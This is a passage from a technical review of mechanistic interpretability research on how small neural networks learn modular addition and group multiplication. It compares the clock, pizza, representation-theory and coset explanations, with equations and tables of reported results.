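where std is the standard deviation. The numerator measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $d$. If the difference determines the logit completely, $q$ is 0. If it has no influence, $q$ is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

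They also intervened on the networks by rewriting the embeddings so that only one or a few circles remained, a procedure they call circle isolation.

| | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements fit only this assignment.)

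With a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's single-circle logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. This is good evidence that Model A isn't using the clock, since the pizza formula predicted in advance which questions the model would get wrong.

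But the logits of an intact network can be misleading. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to all the logits of a constant-attention network, the clock formula did better, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula did better, with 0.99 against 0.85. They traced the discrepancy to a small second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

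$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 40 + 11 at frequency 1, the first part of this term, including its minus sign, is almost exactly 1. The correction is therefore strongest where the pizza is weakest, which makes the total look like a clock's. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction in Model A as extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but judged that these made little difference to the trained network's answers. Either way, a network can compute by averaging and still produce nearly the logits of a clock.

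### The boundary between clocks and pizzas

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues built networks that are partway between Model A and Model B. They replaced each head's attention pattern $M$ with a mixture

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where $J$ is a constant pattern of ones and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives Model A's architecture and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. They trained many one-layer transformers with rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one batch every network had a width of 128 (the length of its residual stream), and in another the widths ranged from 32 to 512.

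Most networks with circular embeddings used the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a sharp change in between. Zhong and colleagues call this an algorithmic phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. The transition can't be detected from accuracy, because they kept only networks that answered every validation question correctly.

The boundary also depends on width. In wider networks, the switch to clocks happened at a higher attention rate, and the boundary was close to a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, since an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. The clock relies on attention for its multiplication, which would explain why wider networks need a higher attention rate to learn it.

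The transition also appeared with a different activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input, so it is not specific to one setup.

The two algorithms aren't entirely exclusive. Some networks had intermediate scores, and Zhong and colleagues think these may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded, so a run can apparently begin developing one algorithm and end with another.

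### Networks without circles

The phase diagram leaves out most of the networks, because only 34.31% of the successful one-layer runs had circular embeddings. The share was lower in deeper networks, at 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the four main directions of variation in its embeddings matched pure waves with a score of at least 99.5%. This cutoff is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have come close. Others were plainly different, including one in which the numbers lay along a line and another in which they followed a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the excluded networks for future work, so nobody had established how the network adds in nearly two thirds of the one-layer runs.

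Later summaries tend to leave this out. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues' paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes the trigonometric method as the algorithm that grokked networks learn, without mentioning alternatives. Circular structure may appear more consistently under some training conditions than others. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main networks used waves of a few frequencies, but those networks were trained on 30% of the questions, while Zhong and colleagues' networks were trained on 80%.

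The non-circular networks lend some support to the view that training selects among mechanisms, since they suggest that the variety goes well beyond two algorithms. But a network that nobody has explained can't count as a third mechanism yet, because it might be implementing a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar form.

### Architecture and seed

Zhong and colleagues attribute the different algorithms to small changes in "hyperparameters and initializations". Their main experiments don't separate the two causes, because each run had a new attention rate as well as a new seed. In one batch, each run also had a new width.

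Still, the sharpness of the boundary suggests that architecture mostly determines whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. If the seed determined this, the two would be mixed together at every attention rate. A comparison of simpler networks without attention also points to architecture. When Zhong and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them, the networks were less likely to form circles and had much higher distance irrelevance.

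The seed probably matters in some configurations. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found a network that used the Pizza algorithm "after several tries", with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Repeated tries with fixed settings differ only in their random choices, so the seed must have affected the outcome. This shows that it can happen, but we can't estimate how often without the number of tries and the results of the others.

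Yip and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about seeds. They trained 151 networks with constant attention, identical except for the seed, which set both the starting weights and the split between training and validation questions. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, as the pizza account requires. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. So the general method was fairly stable across seeds, though perhaps a sixth of the networks departed from it more seriously.

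The frequencies varied from network to network. Most networks used three to five, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Modulo 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because $k$ and $59-k$ give the same cosine wave. There are 23,751 possible sets of four, and two networks with randomly chosen sets would share about half a frequency on average.

It makes sense that the choice of frequencies depends on the seed. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another and leaves every correct sum correct. Training therefore favors no particular frequency, and small differences in the starting weights determine which ones the network uses. Morwani and colleagues prove that the best solution uses every frequency, but their theorem covers a different kind of network, and the networks here use only a few, so the choice is still arbitrary.

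Together, these results suggest that architecture largely determines the algorithm and the seed largely determines the frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) contest the claim about architecture, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

### An algorithm for any group

Chughtai and colleagues asked the same question about a larger family of tasks. In each task, the network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ of a group and has to output their combination, $ab$. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59, called a cyclic group. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form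 a group, called $S_5$, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

The proposed algorithm relies on a branch of mathematics called representation theory. Here a representation is not a pattern of activity in a network. It is a way of assigning a square matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The algorithm has three steps:

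1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of $c$, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is the logit.

If $c$ is the right answer, its inverse cancels $ab$ and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace, so the right answer always has the top score. If the representation gives every element a different matrix, no other answer gets that score.

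For the cyclic group, the matrices are rotations:

$$\rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos wa & -\sin wa\\ \sin wa & \cos wa\end{pmatrix}$$

Take 40 + 30 modulo 59 at frequency 1. The first matrix rotates by 40/59 of a turn and the second by 30/59. Together they rotate by 70/59, which ends in the same place as 11/59. The third step rotates back by $c/59$ of a turn for each candidate $c$, and only $c = 11$ cancels the rotation completely. In general, the trace is

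$$2\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is twice the clock's logit, so the clock is a special case of the group algorithm. Each frequency corresponds to a different representation.

Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, the basic ones from which all others are built. A network can use any selection of them and add their scores. $S_5$ has six, apart from a trivial one that carries no information. Chughtai and colleagues call them sign (one dimension), standard and standard-sign (four each), 5d_a and 5d_b (five each), and 6d (six).

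The sign representation is simple enough to follow by hand. Any rearrangement is a series of swaps, and its sign is +1 if the number of swaps is even and −1 if it is odd. To find the sign of a combination, the network has to multiply two signs $s$ and $t$, which it can do with four ReLU units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = 2st$$

If both signs are +1, the first unit gives 2 and the others give 0. If the signs differ, one of the last two units gives 2, and the total is −2. So a network without attention can multiply, at least when the inputs take only a few values.

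Knowing the sign only narrows 120 possible answers to 60, so a network needs another representation. The $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail used the sign and standard representations. Of its 128 neurons, 7 dealt with the sign, 119 with the standard, and 2 never activated. The network's loss was about 0.000002. Removing the standard product from the neurons raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the sign product raised it only to 0.0009.

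### Fifty seeds and seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same network on $S_5$ with 50 seeds. Most runs learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Standard-sign, 5d_a and 5d_b each appeared less often, at roughly equal rates. None of the 50 runs learned 6d, so its true rate is probably below about 6%, though it could still turn up in a larger sample.

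They also trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two groups made up of the rotations and reflections of a polygon, $S_5$, the rearrangements of six objects, and the even rearrangements of five. For each group they used four seeds and two architectures, a transformer and a plain network with one hidden layer. The transformers learned these representations for addition modulo 113 and for $S_5$:

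| Seed | Frequencies for addition modulo 113 | Representations for $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | sign, standard |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | sign, standard |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in more than one row. Architecture affected the number of representations. For addition modulo 113, the plain networks used between 10 and 15 frequencies, while the transformers used three or four despite having more parameters. Results varied less among the four transformers trained on rearrangements of six objects. All four learned the same five-dimensional representation, and three also learned the sign representation.

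Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support weak universality but not strong universality. All the networks seemed to use the group algorithm, and every feature the researchers found came from the list of irreducible representations, which is the common family that weak universality requires. But the seed affected which representations a network learned, how many and in what order, and strong universality rules out such differences.

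A defender of convergence could argue that two networks that add with different frequencies might count as one mechanism with its inputs relabeled, because frequencies are interchangeable when the modulus is prime. This objection is weaker for $S_5$, because a network with a five-dimensional representation multiplies larger matrices than one with only the sign and standard representations, and no relabeling of the inputs turns one into the other.

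The $S_5$ results also count against simple explanations of what training selects. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the representations with the fewest dimensions, and none with more than four, because four are enough to tell all 120 elements apart. But five-dimensional representations were common. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights. Performance for a given total size of weights is close to the margin in Morwani and colleagues' theorem, so training often found a solution that was not the best by that measure.

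However, Chughtai and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the choice "arbitrary". Across 50 seeds, some representations were common, others were less common, and one never appeared. The sign representation was consistently learned first. Someone who had seen these results could make a decent guess about which representations a new network would learn, but couldn't be certain.

The evidence that every network uses the group algorithm is also stronger for some groups than for others. In the plain networks, the algorithm's formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but only 39% to 85% for $S_5$. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ReLU units, which can multiply matrices only approximately, and point out that the networks still worked when only the predicted products remained. Later work, cited by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and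 colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, instead found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, under identical training conditions.

Chughtai and colleagues found only two of the six possible circuits in their first $S_5$ network, and they found others only by training more networks. They therefore recommend that researchers check any explanation of a behavior in many models. They still hope for something like the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined. Such a table is unusually easy to build for groups, because mathematicians already know the complete list of irreducible representations. Researchers have no such list for a task such as continuing a sentence, so they can't tell how many mechanisms are missing from their sample of networks.

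## The view that the mechanisms are variants of one algorithm

The clock and the pizza both place numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and give each candidate answer a wave-shaped score. McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In December 2025 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the two kinds of transformer Zhong and colleagues had studied also have nearly the same internal geometry. Moisescu-Pareja's group includes all five researchers from the May paper.

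### Adding by remainders

The exact Chinese remainder theorem splits one piece of modular arithmetic into smaller ones. Take 8 + 11 modulo 15, which is 4. Since 15 is 3 × 5, it's enough to work with remainders after division by 3 and by 5:

1. Modulo 3, both 8 and 11 leave 2, and 2 + 2 leaves 1. So the answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13.
2. Modulo 5, 8 leaves 3 and 11 leaves 1, and 3 + 1 is 4. So the answer is 4, 9 or 14.
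3. Only 4 is on both lists.

The theorem guarantees exactly one such number whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor. Each list is one of the blocks called cosets.

A network can do the same thing with waves. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same height at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. A wave of frequency 3 repeats every five numbers. If both waves peak at 4 and the network adds them, 4 scores 2, while the best wrong answers, 10 and 13, score about 1.31.

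### From exact to approximate cosets

This doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and no wave repeats before it has passed through all 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues therefore replaced cosets with sets of numbers at which a wave has almost the same value.

They start from what they call a simple neuron. For a modulus $n$ and a frequency $f$, write $w = 2\pi f/n$. The neuron's input before ReLU is

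$$\cos w(a-s_A) + \cos w(b-s_B)$$

and its output weight for a candidate answer $c$ is proportional to

$$\cos w(c-s_A-s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the numbers at which the neuron's two input waves peak. When $a$ is close to $s_A$ and $b$ is close to $s_B$, the neuron activates strongly and raises the scores of answers close to $s_A+s_B$.

"Close" means close on the neuron's circle. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it one place around the circle, because 17 × 7 is 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. McCracken and colleagues call 7 the step size for this frequency (unrelated to the step size in training). The nearest neighbors of 11 on this circle are 4 and 18, followed by 56 and 25. A wave that peaks at 11 with a height of 1 has a height of 0.99 at 4 and 18, but −0.24 at 12. A run of numbers in steps of 7 is an approximate coset.

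Counting in steps of 7, so that 7 becomes 1 and 14 becomes 2, turns the frequency-17 wave into a frequency-1 wave. This remapping makes neurons of different frequencies comparable. McCracken and colleagues applied it to neurons from the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and to one neuron from a plain network. After remapping, the neurons from all three networks looked alike.

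The abstract algorithm uses a few frequencies and, for each one, a set of neurons that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up the neurons' outputs gives the right answer the highest total, because it is the only number close to the peak at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues compare the variants of this algorithm to implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links. Programmers can implement the same search with different data structures, which produce different compiled code.

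### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, and each adds a cosine of height 1 to the scores. The right answer then scores $m$. For every wrong answer to trail it by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, the number of frequencies should satisfy

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

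For $n = 59$, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, this gives

$$m > \frac{8.16 + 3.22}{3.45 - 1} \approx 4.65$$

so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5 and every wrong one probably scores below 4.5. The number grows slowly, and a modulus of 5,900 would need only nine.

McCracken and colleagues state this bound as a theorem, but their derivation is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which they acknowledge is a poor approximation away from the peak. Still, the estimate agrees with the three to five frequencies that Yip and colleagues found in most of their networks. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve in clock, pizza and plain architectures.

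But this agreement is weak evidence of how the networks compute their waves, because the calculation starts from the final scores and assumes they are a sum of cosines. Any method that produces such a sum would need about the same number of frequencies. The clock and the pizza both produce one, apart from the pizza's extra factor.

### Fitting the template to trained networks

McCracken and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting the simple-neuron formula to every neuron in the first layer, replacing each neuron with its fitted version, and checking whether the network still answered every question correctly. They trained ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight penalty, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten networks kept perfect accuracy. Combinations across large parts of the tested range succeeded. In plain networks, sums of such waves could also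 replace the neurons of deeper layers. In transformers, the deeper layers also needed second-order waves such as $\cos w(a+b)$, which depend directly on the sum $a+b$.

The best evidence for the link to remainders comes from a composite modulus. Among 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, every architecture favored frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. One would not expect this from the general idea of adding up cosines, because a wave at such a frequency can't separate numbers in the same coset. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, along with others that fit no exact coset. The exact theorem needs at least two, so the networks were not simply carrying it out. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons that matched exact cosets and those that didn't, which led them to the approximate version.

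Plain networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding don't fit the template well. The template calls for a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus, but these networks learn every available frequency, which is 29 for modulus 59. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding cuts this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they leave open whether the networks that use every frequency learn something significantly different. Including those networks in the template would require dropping the logarithmic condition.

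The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. A run of numbers of almost any length qualifies, including the positive half of any wave, which contains 29 of the 59 numbers at every frequency modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer simple neurons activate on approximate cosets, and they note that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem. The substantive finding is therefore that neurons follow single waves. Calling the result a remainder algorithm is an interpretation of this, supported mainly by the results for modulus 66.

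### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues asked what shape the activity of a whole group of simple neurons with the same frequency has. With $w = 2\pi f/n$ as before, each neuron's input is $\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$, where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set where the two waves peak. If the two phases are equal, the input becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

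The brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, so the neurons' inputs depend on only two numbers, however many neurons there are. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, which is twice the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm. Plotted with these coordinates, the 3,481 questions fill a disc.

If the phases are independent, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$ each matter separately. The positions of $a$ on one circle and $b$ on another give a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of this torus, with the sum of the two cosines as one coordinate and the sum of the two sines as the other.

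The projection creates the pizza's weak pairs by mapping pairs that are separate on the torus to nearly the same place on the disc. At frequency 1, the points for 40 and 11 nearly cancel, so the pair lands near the center of the disc, as does every other nearly opposite pair.

The clock has a different geometry. It requires $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ by the end of attention. These involve products of the four coordinates, so a first layer made only of simple neurons can't contain them.

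A short calculation shows what the phases do to the network's answers. Suppose each neuron squares its input, and its output wave is shifted by $\phi_L+\phi_R$. (With equal phases, this is the doubling that Yip and colleagues observed.) Averaging over neurons whose phases are spread evenly gives

$$\text{equal phases:}\quad \cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{independent phases:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

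With equal phases, the scores follow the pizza's formula with its extra factor squared; with ReLU units, the factor would not be squared. With independent phases, the scores follow the clock's formula up to a constant, and ReLU changes only the constant. So a network without attention can produce the clock's scores, and the same kind of neuron can produce either pattern, which is a good argument for treating the two as variants. But they behave differently inside the network, since the signal for 40 + 11 at frequency 1 almost vanishes in the pizza and is at full strength in the clock.

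### Phases in trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, like Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B. The other two were plain networks, one that adds the embeddings of the two numbers and one that concatenates them. The main comparison used 703 networks with one hidden layer. It's unclear whether 703 is the total, as the main text suggests, or the number for each architecture, as an appendix states.

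A simple neuron with equal phases is most active when $a = b$. In the adding networks, the input pairs at which the neurons peaked lay exactly on the line $a = b$. In both kinds of transformer, the peaks clustered around this line, with somewhat more spread under ordinary attention. In the concatenating networks, they were scattered widely.

The researchers also examined the original Models A and B. In the group of neurons they plotted from each model, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. A comparable group in a concatenating network needed four directions, each accounting for about a quarter of the variation, as expected for a torus. The result for Model B is surprising because Model B was Zhong and colleagues' example of a clock.

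For deeper networks, they used persistent homology, which detects holes in a cloud of points. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed void. They trained 100 seeds at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, the adding networks and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, while the concatenating networks formed tori. From the second layer on, the first three architectures had discs or circles, and the concatenating networks changed directly from tori to circles.

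Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice".

### How far the evidence rules out the clock

The paper's own comparisons still separate the two kinds of transformer. They use maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart:

| Architectures compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
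|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The neurons in the two kinds of transformer peak in nearly the same places. But the distance between the two kinds is 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures Zhong and colleagues designed to tell clocks from pizzas. The paper labels this a "very strong difference" in its table but describes the two kinds as "very close to each other under all metrics" in its text.

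These distances are scaled to the spread of the data, so a small difference that appears in nearly every network can produce a large value. A distance of 0.775 means that gradient symmetricity can usually distinguish the two kinds of transformer, not that they compute in very different ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found overlap, and neither measure could classify some of the networks. They think the measures mostly detect whether a neuron's two phases differ, which agrees with the calculation above.

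The comparison with the adding networks is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that the mechanisms are variants of one algorithm. Those networks add the embeddings, and both kinds of transformer are far from them on both measures. A caption says this implies that the transformers "are not performing vector addition", although the main text says their first layers contain vector-addition discs. Both statements could be true if the first layer is mostly a disc and the rest of the computation depends on more than that disc.

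In transformers with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons carry a second-order wave in $a+b$ as well as the simple-neuron waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a wave. But this wave is the kind of product that the clock account attributes to attention, so that product seems to exist in these networks, though in a smaller role than the clock account gives it.

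In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, but the small second wave was still enough to make the logits look like a clock's. So a disc that accounts for 99% of a layer's variation might not account for 99% of the layer's contribution to the answer.

Zhong and colleagues' circle-isolation test supports the same conclusion, because Model B's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs. If its first layer used only a disc, it should have failed on nearly opposite pairs, as Model A did. The second-order waves or the slight spread in the phases may supply the missing signal. Removing each from Model B and repeating the test could show whether it does.

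The hole counts can't settle this either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that the method has difficulty detecting small holes, and that every disc they checked by hand in the logits was really a ring with a small hole. The same problem could affect the first layer. By their theorem, any variation in the difference between the two phases produces a torus, but a slight variation produces a torus so flat that the method probably reports a disc.

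The two groups also define their terms differently. Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in a network's output, and say they don't use the circuit that produces this factor. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by the shape of the first layer. Model B can therefore have a pizza-like first layer and still not count as a pizza by Zhong and colleagues' definition.

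There is strong evidence that ordinary attention does not turn the whole first layer into a clock, but the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer use the same circuit is less certain.

### Later work on single-frequency neurons

Both papers rely on the simple neuron, and research in 2026 has largely supported it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained plain networks on the complete table of sums modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. The networks used the same weights for both inputs, so the two phases were equal by design. In the mathematical analysis, several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between input and output grows exponentially faster than the others. This explains how a random seed can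 determine the frequencies without changing the general method. He and colleagues cite both the clock-and-pizza paper and McCracken and colleagues' reply for the finding that networks place numbers on circles, and don't present the two as disagreeing on that point.

In a follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each input its own weights and covered any finite group. They proved that each neuron almost surely ends with a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image. For commutative groups such as addition modulo 59, the phases also spread out evenly. The proof assumes that the units square their input and that the network trains on the complete table, and it relies on an approximation to the early stage of training.

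*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with just one neuron does not force that neuron onto one frequency, and that this holds under several versions of the training rule. McCracken and colleagues had seen a milder form of this when they trained 500 networks for each architecture and width and found that secondary frequencies were more common in the narrower ones. The simple neuron is best seen as a pattern in wide, well-trained networks.

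It's also uncertain which common description should apply beyond modular addition. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn circuits based on exact or approximate cosets, but they tested only cyclic groups. The 2026 theorem, like the work of Chughtai and colleagues, instead describes what neurons learn in terms of irreducible representations. The choice hardly matters for addition modulo 59, because a single wave fits both descriptions, but the two could lead to different predictions for the rearrangements of five objects.

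### One algorithm or a broader description

McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas differ, writing that the features in their template can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits". But they use "algorithm" to mean a strategy that the whole network follows, whereas Zhong and colleagues used it for the steps by which a circuit turns two embeddings into a score. In an appendix, they refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. They place their shared solution at the level of what the system computes. On that reading, it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, whose claim was about the procedure.

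The December paper does challenge them on the procedure, saying that Model B's attention doesn't do what the clock account requires. In a shorter workshop version, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make a softer claim. They say that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. This fits the second-order waves better than the claim that the clock never occurs. It is also close to Zhong and colleagues' own suggestion that some networks might be hybrids.

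The concatenating networks raise the same issue of how broadly to describe an algorithm. Their first layer is a torus, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count them as using the common method because all four architectures carry out the same overall map from a torus to a circle, which takes the points for $a$ and $b$ to the point for $a+b$. This map adds two angles, and it is the clock's multiplication step. Any network that starts with numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle has to carry it out, even if its intermediate steps have nothing in common with those of other networks. The map by itself is therefore weak evidence for a shared algorithm, and the single-wave neurons are much better evidence.

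The claim could be false, because a network could solve the task without waves. The best place to look for such a network is among the many that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings weren't circular. Some of these may still use waves. One had looping curves that resemble Lissajous figures, which appear when waves of different frequencies are plotted against each other, so it may have been adding waves. For their width experiment, McCracken and colleagues said they kept networks with near-perfect accuracy and didn't mention circular embeddings, and they still found that single waves fit most neurons. But they used their own training settings, and nobody has reported fitting simple neurons to the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded.

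Even if every network passed that test, the abstract algorithm would leave out details an engineer might want to know. It is enough to predict that a network trained modulo 59 will use a handful of frequencies and give wave-shaped scores. But predicting whether added noise will affect 40 + 11 more than 20 + 20 also requires knowing that network's frequencies and phases.

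## The view that the evidence does not fix even one network's mechanism

Researchers debating clocks, pizzas and their common template assume that they can identify a given network's mechanism, which skeptics question. If several explanations of one network pass the same tests, two research groups can describe similar networks differently, and readers may mistake a difference between the explanations for a difference between the networks.

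### Two explanations of the same task

Two teams have reached different conclusions about networks trained on $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up a matrix for each rearrangement and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They concluded that the networks work with subgroups, which are smaller groups inside $S_5$, and their cosets, the equal-sized blocks made by shifting a subgroup. On their account, the network rules out the blocks that can't contain the answer.

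The simplest part of this circuit tracks a rearrangement's sign (+1 for an even number of swaps, −1 for an odd number). One neuron takes the sign of the first input, subtracts the sign of the second, and applies ReLU:

| First input | Second input | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |
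| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |

(The paper's text swaps the two middle cases, but its diagram agrees with this table.) When the neuron is active, the combination must be odd. When it is inactive, the combination could be odd or even, because ReLU has turned the −2 into 0. A second neuron that subtracts in the opposite order is active exactly when the first neuron's subtraction gives −2, so if both are inactive, the combination is even.

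For the sign, the two explanations are equivalent, because multiplying signs amounts to sorting rearrangements into two blocks of 60. They differ for other subgroups. Another neuron helps determine whether the combination moves object 5 to place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement to act moves object 5 to place $j$, and the second moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 1. The combination moves object 5 to place 1 only if $j = k$. The neuron's weights turn $j$ into −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 and $k$ into 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when $j = k$. If the neuron is active, the network can lower the scores of the 24 rearrangements that move object 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of object and place, enough to tell all 120 rearrangements apart.

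Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the rearrangements of six objects. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's activity. In most neurons, less than a millionth of the variation in activity was within cosets. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits a mechanism based on cosets equally well. For example, the logits follow the trace formula because the trace rises and falls with the number of cosets that two rearrangements share.

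The choice of explanation can even change how many mechanisms there seem to be. Stander and colleagues found circuits built on one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, that used one five-dimensional representation in some runs and a different one in others. These runs learned different circuits according to the matrix explanation but the same circuit according to the coset explanation.

### Tests that a wrong explanation also passes

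Stander and colleagues then altered the trained networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it intact. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution should stop the numbers from canceling, while flipping both signs should not. The results matched these predictions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so its networks can't be using the coset circuit. The results were much the same:

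| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

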